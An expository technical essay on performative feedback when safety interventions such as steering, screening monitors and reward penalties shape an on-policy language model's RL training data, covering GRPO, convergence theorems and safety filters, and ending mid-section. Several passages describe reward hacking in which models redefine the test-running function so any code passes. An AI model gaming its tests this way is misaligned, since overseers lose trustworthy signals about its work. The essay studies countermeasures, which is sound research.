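# Performative feedback when safety interventions change an on-policy learner's training data

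## On-policy fine-tuning and the places a safety component can enter it

Performative feedback is a model's influence on its own future training data. For example, a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto another road changes the traffic that the next forecast has to fit. The theory of performative prediction covers such cases, including the conditions under which repeated retraining settles. Language models that learn by reinforcement learning (RL), a cycle of producing outputs, scoring them and adjusting the model, are an extreme case because they train on text they have just written. Developers often add a safety component to that cycle, such as a filter, a monitor or an extra instruction, to prevent unwanted behaviour. If the component alters the text, it changes what the next version of the model learns from, and the component then acts on that version's text. Hardly any published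 work applies performative prediction directly to this arrangement, so understanding how it behaves requires combining theorems about simpler learners with a handful of experiments on language models.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, built one such loop. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems, and scored each answer by running unit tests on it. They deliberately allowed an answer to redefine the function that runs the tests, so that any code could pass. Getting a high score in this way, without doing the task, is called reward hacking. In one version of the experiment, Wu and Tang tried to suppress it by steering, which means changing a model's activations (the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer) while it writes. They took 60 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the speaker wanted to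 take an illegitimate shortcut, and averaged the difference in activations to get a "shortcut" direction. While the model generated training answers, they subtracted the part of its activations along that direction.

Steering of this kind also works at realistic scale. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) used it to reduce reward hacking by Qwen3.5-27B on coding tasks of up to 120 turns. The paper compares two operations on an activation h, using a direction v of length one. *Addition* replaces h by h + s·v at every token, with the same strength s whatever h is. *Capping* replaces h by h − max(0, p − τ)·v, where p is the projection of h onto v, so it changes h only when p exceeds a threshold τ. With τ set to zero, capping is the operation that Wu and Tang used. Meek and colleagues steered a finished model and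 never trained on the results, whereas Wu and Tang trained on their steered outputs, so their steering affected the model it later acted on.

### One training step

The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. It is written π_θ(y | x), where θ is the weights, x the prompt and y the output. A *rollout* is one complete output or, for an agent that acts over many turns, one complete episode. Wu and Tang trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A step in their set-up runs as follows.

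1. The trainer draws 16 programming problems.
2. For each problem the policy writes a group of 16 rollouts, 256 in all.
3. Each rollout earns a reward R: 0.5 if the code compiles, and 3 more if it passes every test.
4. The trainer computes an advantage for each rollout, A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R), where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rollout's own group. The original GRPO does the same; the version in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) leaves the division out.
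5. The update moves the weights along the average of A_i · ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x). Rollouts that beat their group's mean become more probable and the rest become less so.

GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, so each rollout is compared with the others in its group. PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO descends from, instead trains a second network to predict how well the policy should do. One drawback of GRPO is that it doesn't distinguish between the parts of a rollout when it assigns credit. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO assigns a single value to every token in a rollout, so the harmless opening lines of a cheating answer are reinforced as much as the line that overwrites the tests.

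The full objective also includes a clipped ratio of new to old probabilities, which limits how far the policy can move on one batch, and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. If the trainer takes only one gradient step per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratio equals one and the update is the rule in step 5 plus the drift penalty.

In an invented example, 12 of the 16 rollouts on a hard problem compile but fail the tests, one solves the problem, and three overwrite the tests. The 12 failures each get a reward of 0.5 and the other four each get 3.5, so the mean is 1.25. Subtracting the mean gives each failure an advantage of −0.75 and each of the other four +2.25, so the update reinforces four rollouts, three of which are cheats. This example and the later table omit the division by the standard deviation because it rescales a group's advantages without changing their signs.

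### Sampler and learner

Learning is *on-policy* when the rollouts come from the current version of the policy, and *off-policy* when they come from anything else, such as an older version or another model. On-policy data always depend on the policy, but this is not a problem in itself because the update rule accounts for how changing the weights changes the outputs. The objective is expected reward, Σ π_θ(y)R(y), and its gradient is Σ π_θ(y)R(y)∇ log π_θ(y), an average over outputs that the policy itself produces.

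Fresh data also seem to help in practice. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments compared fine-tuning on the initial model's correct answers with fine-tuning on the current model's correct answers. The two methods performed similarly early in training, but using the current model's answers worked clearly better later, once the initial model's answers no longer resembled what the trained model would write.

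All of this assumes that the distribution that generates the rollouts is also the one used in the update. The *sampler* is the system that produces the rollouts, which includes the policy and whatever acts on it. The *learner* is the policy whose probabilities and weights the update uses. Unlike in textbook descriptions, the two differ in real systems even before anyone adds a safety component. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that the fast engine that generates rollouts and the slower one that computes gradients can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. For a few tokens, one engine put the probability at 1 and the other at 0.

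Because large training runs generate text and update weights in parallel, the weights that generated a rollout can also differ from the ones being updated. In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), rollouts can be two training steps old. *Motif 3* (2026) describes limiting this lag to one step and tagging each rollout with the version of the weights that generated it.

The standard repair is importance weighting. The trainer multiplies each token's contribution by the learner's probability for it divided by the sampler's, so a token that is twice as likely under the sampler as under the learner counts half. Very large ratios make training erratic, so trainers truncate them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) truncates them at 2.0, and *Motif 3* truncates them to the range from 0.2 to 5.0. In current practice, "on-policy" thus means something like "nearly on-policy, with corrections". A steering vector opens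 the same kind of gap between sampler and learner, but it is meant to remove a particular behaviour, whereas numerical disagreement between two engines has no such target.

### Where the component acts

*DeepSeekMath* splits any training method into a source of data, a reward function, and an algorithm that turns the two into a weight on each output's gradient. A safety component can attach to any of these three parts.

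A safety component can intervene on individual actions or tokens. A filter inspects the action the policy proposes and substitutes another if the proposal is unsafe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines such a filter as a function of the current state and the proposed action. A mask acts earlier, setting the probability of forbidden actions to zero before the policy chooses. Top-p sampling in language models is closely related to masking because it discards the least likely tokens at each position, though it is usually used to improve the text rather than to make it safer.

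A safety component can act on **the activations during generation**, as Wu and Tang's steering does. It shifts the probabilities of all tokens without forbidding any.

A safety component can enter through the prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) includes experiments with "defensive prompting", an added instruction not to modify the tests. In inoculation prompting, the developer instead asks for the hack, or says it is acceptable, during training and then removes the request, hoping the model will associate the behaviour with the request. A developer can also generate rollouts under an instruction against cheating, then compute the update with that instruction removed from the prompt.

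A safety component can help choose which rollouts the learner trains on. A monitor, which may be another language model or a small classifier that reads activations, flags suspicious rollouts, and the trainer drops them. The blog post *Steering RL Training* calls this screening.

**The reward.** A monitor's score can be used to lower a rollout's reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) distinguishes a thresholded penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount once the score passes a cut-off, from a progressive one, which grows with the score. Wu and Tang's preferred remedy also changes the reward. It measures how strongly each rollout expresses the shortcut direction they used for steering, and multiplies the reward of above-average rollouts by 1 − α·σ(z), where z is the standardised score and σ maps it to between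 0 and 1. They call this a discount, but at the strength they chose, α = 2, the factor is negative for every rollout it is applied to, so even a full reward of 3.5 becomes negative.

Some methods change only the update and leave rollouts and rewards as they are. Gradient routing, one of several training-time interventions that Wong and colleagues list, masks gradients so that certain data can change only certain weights. Steering can also affect only the update, if the developer turns it on while computing gradients and leaves it off during generation.

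Filters, steering and prompts change the rollouts. Penalties and interventions in the update change only the learning signal for the current batch, though they affect later rollouts through the weights, as any training does. Screening can be described either way. For questions about feedback, it is more useful to treat it as a change to the rollouts, because the surviving data are distributed as if they came from a sampler that never triggers the monitor. It can also be treated as a change to the learning signal, since the policy generates the same rollouts it would have without screening and a dropped rollout is equivalent to one with a gradient weight of zero.

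The invented group of 16 shows why the distinction matters. Suppose steering turns the three cheats into ordinary failures, screening catches all three, and a penalty of 3 cancels what they gained from the tests.

| Component | Group mean | Advantage of cheats | Advantage of the correct solution | Advantage of honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | +2.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| Steering | 0.69 | no cheats in the group | +2.81 | −0.19 |
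| Screening | 0.73 | dropped | +2.77 | −0.23 |
| Penalty | 0.69 | −0.19 | +2.81 | −0.19 |

Steering and the penalty give the trainer the same 16 rewards, one of 3.5 and fifteen of 0.5. Only the penalty makes the update push directly against cheating, because the samples then include cheats with a negative advantage. With steering, the samples include no cheats, so the update may leave the unsteered policy's tendency to cheat unchanged.

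### Three questions to ask of any such loop

A safety component may itself change with the policy. The filter that Oh and colleagues define does not. Given the same state and proposed action, it makes the same substitution however much the policy has changed, so we can count it as part of the environment. In contrast, Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, re-estimate their steering vectors during training from the policy's own correct and incorrect rollouts. They steer to diversify a model's attempts at a problem, not for safety, but the mechanism is the same.

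Wu and Tang's component is somewhere in between. Their direction stays fixed, and they found that directions extracted again after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original. But the component subtracts that direction from activations that the current weights produce, so the same subtraction can affect a later version's text differently. Monitors vary in the same way. Wong and colleagues run their classifiers on the activations of the model in training, whereas many earlier projects ran them on a frozen copy. Whether a component depends on the current weights affects the distribution map, which is the function from each model to the data it gives rise to. The stability results of performative prediction depend on this map.

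When a safety component restricts a policy's actions, the learner can compute its update from the probabilities of the restricted system that produced the rollouts or from those of the policy alone. Huang and Ontañón (2020) give a small example in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. A policy has four equally likely actions, and a mask forbids the third. The policy takes the first and earns a reward of 1. If the learner applies the mask too, the gradient on the four scores is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), and the forbidden action's score doesn't change. If the learner ignores the mask, the gradient is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), and the update lowers the forbidden action's score even though the policy had no chance to take that action. They call this naive masking. It can work well on simple tasks, but in the *Gym-μRTS* (2021) experiments on a complete strategy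 game, applying the mask in the update clearly worked better.

The loss can be made consistent with how the rollouts were sampled in two ways, which train different things. *DeepSeek-V3.2* stores which tokens top-p sampling excluded and excludes them for the learner too, which trains the policy and the top-p truncation as one system. Zeng and colleagues apply truncated importance weights, which push the update back towards what the policy alone would have learned from its own rollouts. The GRPO loss as Wu and Tang write it does neither. It has no term for the steering and treats every rollout as a draw from the policy.

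*Will the component be present after training?* Oh and colleagues keep their filter at deployment, and their guarantee covers the policy and the filter together. Zeng and colleagues deploy without steering, and inoculation prompting requires removing the prompt after training. Removing a component can reduce performance if the policy has come to rely on it. In a resource-gathering task, Huang and Ontañón's agents earned a return of 40 with the mask on. Without the mask after training, the return fell to about 34 on the smallest map and about 17 on the largest. A developer who plans to remove a steering vector faces a similar risk when the steered model generates every training rollout, because none of the data comes from the model users will get. Zeng and colleagues avoid this extreme by generating a quarter of each group of rollouts without steering.

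## Performative stability and when repeated retraining converges

A model that shapes its own training data may settle, drift or cycle, depending largely on how strongly it affects the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field, made this precise. Most of its examples involve people, such as a borrower whose high predicted risk of default leads a bank to charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. But the paper's definitions refer only to models and the data they produce, so they also apply to a policy whose rollouts pass through a filter before the learner sees them.

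### Stable models and optimal models

Let z denote one data point and D(θ) the distribution that the distribution map assigns to a model with parameters θ. In a training loop with a safety component, D(θ) is the distribution of the rollouts that reach the learner after the component has acted. The map has no memory, meaning that the environment responds to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

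A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on z. Ordinary learning averages the loss over a fixed distribution, but here the average depends on two models: the one that produced the data and the one under evaluation. The *decoupled performative risk* keeps them separate. It is the average loss of θ′ on data that θ produced:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The *performative risk* is a model's average loss on its own data, PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ).

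In *repeated risk minimization*, a developer collects data from the current model, fits the best possible model to those data, and repeats. One round takes θ to G(θ), the model θ′ that minimises DPR(θ, θ′). A *performatively stable point* is a model with G(θ) = θ, so it is already the best model for the data it produces. A *performative optimum* is a model with the lowest performative risk.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. The developer only has to collect data from one model, retrain, and see whether the model changes. To confirm an optimum, the developer would need to know what data every other model would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare stable points to echo chambers because a stable model looks optimal on the data it produces, even if a better model exists.

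Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX. The model predicts this probability as 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The term εθX is performative because, when X is +1, a model that predicts a higher chance of heads makes heads more common. The best model for the data that θ produces matches the coin's bias, so G(θ) = μ + εθ. The table uses μ = ε = 0.2 and starts from θ = 0.

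| Model θ | Chance of heads when X = +1 | Best model for these data | Loss on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.2 | 0.2500 |
| 0.2 | 0.740 | 0.24 | 0.1940 |
| 0.24 | 0.748 | 0.248 | 0.1886 |
| 0.248 | 0.7496 | 0.2496 | 0.1877 |
| 0.25 (stable point) | 0.750 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimum) | 0.767 | 0.267 | 0.1833 |

Retraining approaches the stable point, μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333, where the model predicts heads with a chance of 0.833 although the true chance is 0.767. The optimum still has a lower loss than the stable point because exaggerating the coin's bias makes the coin more biased, and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish these two ways to achieve a low loss, fitting the present data well and moving the data to where prediction is easier. On the stable point's data, the optimum would have a higher loss than the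 stable model (0.1944 against 0.1875), but the shift in the data reduces its loss by more than this difference. Retraining from the optimum would move the model to 0.267 and then back towards 0.25.

### Why weak feedback settles

The main convergence theorem depends on three constants.

- The sensitivity ε is the most the data can move per unit of change in the model. The theorem measures movement by the Wasserstein-1 or earth mover's distance: if each distribution is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work (amount of earth times distance carried) that turns one pile into the other. The map is ε-sensitive if W₁(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖ for every pair of models.
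- The smoothness β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes. The gradient is always taken with respect to the model's parameters. When the data point moves from z to z′, the gradient may change by at most β‖z − z′‖, and the same limit applies when the model moves and the data point stays put. Perdomo and colleagues call this joint smoothness.
- The strong convexity γ is a minimum amount of upward curvature. At a distance r from any point, the loss must lie at least (γ/2)r² above the straight line that touches it at that point.

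With these constants, Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining satisfies

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) · ‖θ − φ‖.

The argument is short.

1. G(φ) is the best model for φ's data, so its average gradient on those data is zero. (This assumes that the best model isn't at the edge of the permitted range. The full proof covers that case too.)
2. Now evaluate G(φ) on θ's data instead. The two distributions are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart, and the gradient changes by at most β per unit of movement in the data. The average gradient at G(φ) is therefore at most εβ‖θ − φ‖ in size.
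3. Strong convexity means that a model far from the best one has a large gradient. On θ's data the best model is G(θ), so the gradient at G(φ) is at least γ‖G(φ) − G(θ)‖. Combining this with step 2 and dividing by γ gives the result.

If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1 and each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one stable point, and retraining approaches it from any starting model. After t rounds, the remaining distance is at most (εβ/γ)^t times the initial distance. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.2. The distance to 0.25 shrinks at exactly this rate in the table, from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002, and a fourth round brings it below 0.001. With a factor of 0.99, the same precision could take about 550 rounds, so a loop that only narrowly satisfies the condition may not settle within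 a realistic training run.

If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data point, a stable point is at most 2Lε/γ from an optimum. For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, L is 2 and the bound is 0.4, while the actual gap is 0.083. Weak feedback therefore makes retraining converge and keeps the result close to the best available model.

### What happens when a premise fails

Perdomo and colleagues show that the theorem needs all of its premises. Their counterexamples are small enough to work through by hand.

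Without strong convexity, any amount of feedback can prevent convergence. Let the loss be βyθ, which is linear in θ, with β > 0 and θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y be εθ. If θ is positive, then y is positive and retraining sets θ to −1. That makes y negative, so the next retraining sets θ to 1. The model θ = 0 is stable, but retraining from any other start alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε > 0 is.

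Strong convexity doesn't guarantee that retraining converges if the loss has a sharp corner, where its gradient jumps. Perdomo and colleagues use such a loss and again set y = εθ. The best response depends on where the corner falls, and a small change in y can move the corner a long way. Starting from θ = 2, retraining moves the model to −1/(2ε) and then back to 2. Weaker feedback (smaller ε) makes the swings wider. With ε = 0.1, the model alternates between 2 and −5.

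The third counterexample has a well-behaved loss, (y − θ)², and strong feedback. The outcome is y = 1 + εθ, so retraining maps θ to 1 + εθ. Since β equals γ here, the theorem requires ε < 1. At ε = 1, θ grows by 1 every round and no stable point exists. At ε = 1.5, there is a stable point at θ = −2, but retraining from θ = 0 moves away from it, to 1, then 2.5, then 4.75.

In the threshold case, the loss is again (y − θ)² with θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 when θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. A model that predicts 1 produces only zeros, and a model that predicts 0 produces only ones, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0. No stable point exists, although θ = 1/2 is the performative optimum. No finite ε bounds the sensitivity of this map, because two models on either side of 1/2 produce completely different data however close together they are.

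The threshold case has no stable point, whereas in the first two counterexamples retraining cycles around a stable point that it never reaches. Herbert Simon's 1954 argument about election forecasts, retold by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, explains why. In a square plot with the current model on the horizontal axis and the retrained model on the vertical axis, a stable point is any place where the curve meets the diagonal. A continuous curve from the left edge to the right edge has to meet the diagonal somewhere, but the threshold curve jumps over it. Similarly, Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point exists for any finite ε if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters stay within a bounded region.

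A safety component with a cut-off doesn't always create such a jump. Suppose a fixed filter blocks every rollout that scores above some threshold. Because the policy samples its rollouts at random, a small change in its weights changes the share of blocked rollouts only slightly, and the data shift smoothly. A rule that turns steering on for the whole run once the measured rate of cheating passes 5% is more dangerous, because two nearly identical policies, one just below 5% and one just above, would produce clearly different data.

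### Loops that break the condition and still converge

The condition εβ/γ < 1 is sufficient for convergence. It is tight for the class of problems as a whole, because when the ratio is 1 or more, retraining fails to converge on some problem with those constants. A particular loop with a ratio above 1 may still converge, since the constants describe the worst case over all models and all data points, including models that the training run never comes near.

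The simulations in the original paper show that retraining can converge even when the proven conditions for convergence aren't met. Perdomo and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on 18,357 records from a credit-scoring dataset. Their simulated applicants responded by shifting three of their features, such as the number of open credit lines, by ε times the classifier's weights. With the constants the paper reports, γ/β is below 0.03, so only the smallest sensitivity they tried, ε = 0.01, met the condition for full retraining. No setting met the stricter condition under which they had proved that training by gradient steps converges. The gradient runs still converged when ε was small, and diverged when it was large.

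A loop can also converge without having the unique stable point that the theorem guarantees. An invented example uses the squared loss again, with the outcome y = tanh(3θ), an S-shaped curve that is steep near zero and flat further out. The sensitivity is 3, three times the limit. Retraining from 0.1 gives 0.29, 0.70, 0.97 and 0.99, and settles at about 0.995. Retraining from −0.1 settles at about −0.995. If these two points stood for honest and cheating policies, a small difference at the start would decide which one the loop reached. When feedback is strong, showing that a loop settles is therefore not enough, because where it settles may depend on where it started.

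### Gradient steps instead of full retraining

Reinforcement learning doesn't find the best model for each batch. It takes one or a few gradient steps and then generates new rollouts. The closest procedure in the theory is *repeated gradient descent*:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η · E[∇ℓ(z; θ_t)], with z drawn from D(θ_t) and η the step size.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated gradient descent converges if ε < γ/((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)) and η is at most 2/(β + γ). Even with tiny steps, this limit on ε is stricter than γ/β, and they left open whether the stricter limit was necessary. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a later analysis showing that, with a suitable step size, the method converges whenever ε < γ/β. This works because the gradient on the current data differs from the gradient on the stable point's data by at most εβ times the distance to the stable point, while the gradient on the stable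 point's data is at least γ times that distance. If εβ is less than γ, the difference is too small to reverse the direction of the step. The result also holds when each step uses a single random data point, if the steps shrink over time.

Small steps can also converge where full retraining does not. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical* gives a pricing example, with numbers added here for illustration. A shop sells a product at a baseline price of 5 and can change the price by θ, between −5 and 5. Average demand is 6 − 2θ. Full retraining takes the current demand as given, so if demand is positive, it raises the price as far as it can. Demand then turns negative (the toy model allows this), so the next retraining cuts the price as far as it can, and the cycle repeats. Gradient descent with small steps settles at θ = 3, but average demand there is zero, and so is revenue.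 The shop would have earned 30 by leaving the price alone, and 32 at the optimum, θ = −1. The bound on the distance between stable points and optima does not help here because the loss is linear in θ, so γ is zero.

Gradient descent ends up at such a point because it ignores the effect of each step on the data. The full gradient of the performative risk includes that effect:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ log p_θ(z)],

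where p_θ(z) is the probability of z under D(θ). Repeated gradient descent uses only the first term. In reinforcement learning the loss is the negative reward, which depends on the rollout and not directly on the weights. The first term is then zero, and the second is the ordinary policy gradient with its sign reversed. It follows that a trainer who uses unaltered on-policy rollouts is working towards a performative optimum, and is not simply retraining. Fine-tuning a model on a selection of its own outputs, by contrast, is simple retraining. Training on steered rollouts in the way Wu and Tang did is neither, because their update ignores the steering and so doesn't follow the full gradient of the system that produced the data. The convergence theorems can guide intuition about such a loop, but they don't cover it.

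### Neural networks

Strong convexity in the weights is the premise that fails most clearly for neural networks. A network's loss has many minima, and different weights can give identical predictions. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by requiring strong convexity in the predictions instead. Squared error, for example, is strongly convex in the prediction even when the prediction is a complicated function of the weights. They also assume that the data depend on the model only through its predictions. This is plausible for most applications, since a borrower, for instance, responds to a credit decision rather than to the weights behind it.

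Their theorem measures the distance between two models by the average squared difference in their predictions, ‖f − f′‖², over a fixed base distribution. It measures the shift in the data by the chi-squared divergence, the integral of (p′ − p)²/p, where p and p′ are the two models' data densities. Sensitivity now means that this divergence is at most ε‖f − f′‖². Two more constants enter. M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to a prediction. C ensures that no model's data hide a disagreement between two other models: the squared distance on the base distribution can be at most C times the squared distance on any model's own data. One round of retraining then multiplies the distance between two models' predictions by at most

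√(Cε) · M/γ,

where γ is the strong convexity in the predictions. If this factor is below 1 and the set of possible prediction functions is convex, retraining converges to a single set of predictions, though many different weights might produce them.

A network of fixed size doesn't satisfy that last requirement, because a third network of the same size usually can't reproduce the average of two networks' predictions. Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case with squared error, in which the factor doubles and retraining converges to a neighbourhood of the stable predictions. The size of the neighbourhood depends on how well the network can approximate the ideal predictor.

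Using the chi-squared divergence places a stricter requirement on the data. The divergence is infinite if one model produces outputs that another never does, so all models must produce data over the same range. A safety component can meet this requirement if it always forbids the same outputs, but it may not if the forbidden outputs change with the policy. Mofakhami and colleagues also show that the earth mover's distance can't replace the chi-squared divergence here. In their counterexample, each model is a line through the origin whose slope, up to a constant factor, is a number *a* between 1 and 3. Retraining turns *a* into 3.75/*a*, so *a* can alternate between 1.5 and 2.5 for any value of ε.

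They tested the theorem on credit-scoring data with a two-layer network of six hidden units. In their simulation, an applicant whom the model rejects returns with some features redrawn at random, and the chance of rejection is the model's prediction plus a constant δ. Here the factor in the weaker theorem is 2(1 − δ)/δ, which is below 1 when δ exceeds 0.67. Retraining converged at δ = 0.7 and 0.9, as predicted. A similar two-layer network in the ICLR Blogposts article also reached a point where the gradient on its own data vanished, though no theorem covered that case. Without convexity, a vanishing gradient shows only that small changes to the weights bring no immediate gain, and a very different model might still do better on the same data.

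These experiments differ greatly from training a language model. The usual log loss for language models also breaks one of the premises. Its gradient grows without limit as the predicted probability of the observed token approaches zero, so M is infinite unless something keeps that probability away from zero. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) describes its results on retraining language models as echoing the stability theorems, which is a looser connection than satisfying their premises. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention extensions to reinforcement learning in environments that change with the policy, and to generative models that train partly on their own output, but these also require the feedback to be weak enough.

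### Strong feedback and discontinuous data

When εβ/γ is above 1, there is unlikely to be an efficient general method for finding a stable model, whether by retraining or otherwise. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model. The ratio only has to exceed 1 by a small amount, proportional to the precision required, though efficient algorithms still exist for ratios even closer to 1. A developer could penalize large weights to increase γ until the ratio falls below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the equilibria worth finding. Like the original condition, the hardness result concerns the worst problem in the class,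 and some problems with a ratio above 1 are still easy. The tanh example has a ratio of 3 and settles within a few rounds.

Another response is to use a mixture of models instead of a single one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) defines stability for a mixture from which the developer draws one model at random each time. A mixture is stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. Such mixtures are easy to find, and the proof of this places no restrictions on the distribution map, which may be discontinuous.

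The result relies on online learning, in which an algorithm chooses a model in each round and then sees that round's loss. Its *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero, even against an adversary who picks each loss after seeing the chosen model. The guarantee therefore covers data that respond to the model. Farina and Perdomo show that if a no-regret algorithm runs for T rounds, the uniform mixture of its T models is stable up to an expected error of regret/T. Sampling noise also contributes to the error, but it averages to zero. For gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps, the error falls like 1/√T if the loss is convex and like (log T)/T if it is strongly convex.

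In the threshold case, retraining on the latest data alone gives the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0. An equal mixture of those two models isn't stable, because each has a loss of 1 on its own data, while a constant prediction of 1/2 would have had a loss of 1/4. Retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret algorithm for this loss. Starting from 0, it produces the models 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching 1/2. The outcomes keep switching between 0 and 1, and 1/2 is not a stable model, because on its own it produces only zeros. But an equal mixture of these models produces nearly equal numbers of zeros and ones, and no fixed prediction does noticeably better than the mixture on those data.

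This stability is weaker than what the original theorem provides. It applies to the whole collection of models, not to the last one, which a developer would normally release. It can also hold when the loop never settles, because a policy could keep switching between two kinds of behaviour as long as no fixed policy would have done better on the combined data.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, prove that if εβ/γ is at most 1 and the mixture meets a slightly stronger definition of stability, the average of its models is a single stable model. This includes the boundary case of exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can fail. The theorem assumes a bounded range, so it is consistent with the earlier counterexample at ε = 1, where the model could grow forever. On a bounded range, that example has a stable point at the upper edge.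 Their algorithm also needs far fewer deployments than online learning. For d parameters and a precision of δ, the number grows roughly as d·log(1/δ), whereas the earlier guarantee needed a number polynomial in 1/δ. This is useful for a model with a few dozen parameters but not for a language model with billions, and the algorithm also requires a convex loss.

The work on online algorithms also drops the assumption that the data depend only on the current model. In large training runs, rollouts can lag behind the weights, so the data can depend on several recent models. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend in any way on the whole history of models. The result then guarantees that, on average over the run, no fixed model would have done much better on the data the learner actually saw.

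## Fixed safety filters, which leave an ordinary learning problem

A safety filter can alter many of a policy's actions without making the training loop harder to analyse. If its output depends only on the current state and the proposed action, the filter is part of the environment, like a locked door. The rule that turns an action into its consequences then stays the same throughout training, so an ordinary RL algorithm can learn it by trial and error.

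### The filtered decision process

RL theory describes an environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of each next state, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A filter φ takes the state s and the proposed action a and returns the action that the system executes, φ(s, a). Oh and colleagues build the filter into the environment. Their *filtered MDP* keeps the actions and the discount factor but replaces the other two rules:

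P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

Neither rule depends on the policy's weights, so the result is simply another MDP. The learner doesn't need to know that the filter exists.

To decide which proposals a filter should override, Oh and colleagues start from a set of failure states, such as a car touching a wall. Blocking only the actions that cause immediate failure would be too late, because a car one metre from the wall at full speed hasn't failed yet but can no longer stop. They therefore use Ω*, the largest set of states that a suitable policy can stay inside forever without failing. An action is safe if every state it can lead to is in Ω*. A *perfect*, or least-restrictive, filter meets two conditions in every state of Ω*:

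1. Whatever the policy proposes, the filter returns a safe action.
2. If the proposal is already safe, the filter leaves it alone.

### What the theorem guarantees

Apart from some technical conditions, Oh and colleagues' theorem assumes that every training episode starts in Ω*, that transitions and rewards follow fixed rules, that rewards are bounded, and that a perfect filter exists and never changes. Its three parts use these premises differently.

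*Safety during training* needs only the safe start and condition 1. Each executed action leads to another state in Ω*, where the filter again returns a safe action. This argument doesn't depend on the policy or the learning algorithm, so even a policy that proposes random actions stays safe.

*Convergence* follows because the filtered MDP also has fixed rules and bounded rewards, so an algorithm proven to converge on all such MDPs must converge on this one too. The proof's other requirements, such as suitable step sizes and enough exploration, still have to hold with the filter in place. The theorem doesn't provide a guarantee for an algorithm that lacks such a proof.

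*Optimality* means that the best policy in the filtered MDP, run through the same filter, earns as much as the best policy that never risks failure. The proof compares two equations for the value of a state, which is the discounted reward that the best policy can expect from there. In the filtered MDP this value satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ·E[V(s′)] }, with s′ drawn from P(· | s, φ(s, a)).

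As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones, because condition 1 ensures that φ(s, a) is always safe and condition 2 ensures that it reaches every safe action. The maximum is therefore the same as the maximum over safe actions. Because γ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two problems have the same optimal value. A policy within some margin of the optimum in the filtered MDP is thus within the same margin of the best safe policy, provided the filter stays on.

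### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the *Goal* task, a small car drives to a fixed point among four pillars inside a square wall. In the *Circle* task, the car earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall. They trained each policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, using five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on *Goal* and 150,000 on *Circle*.

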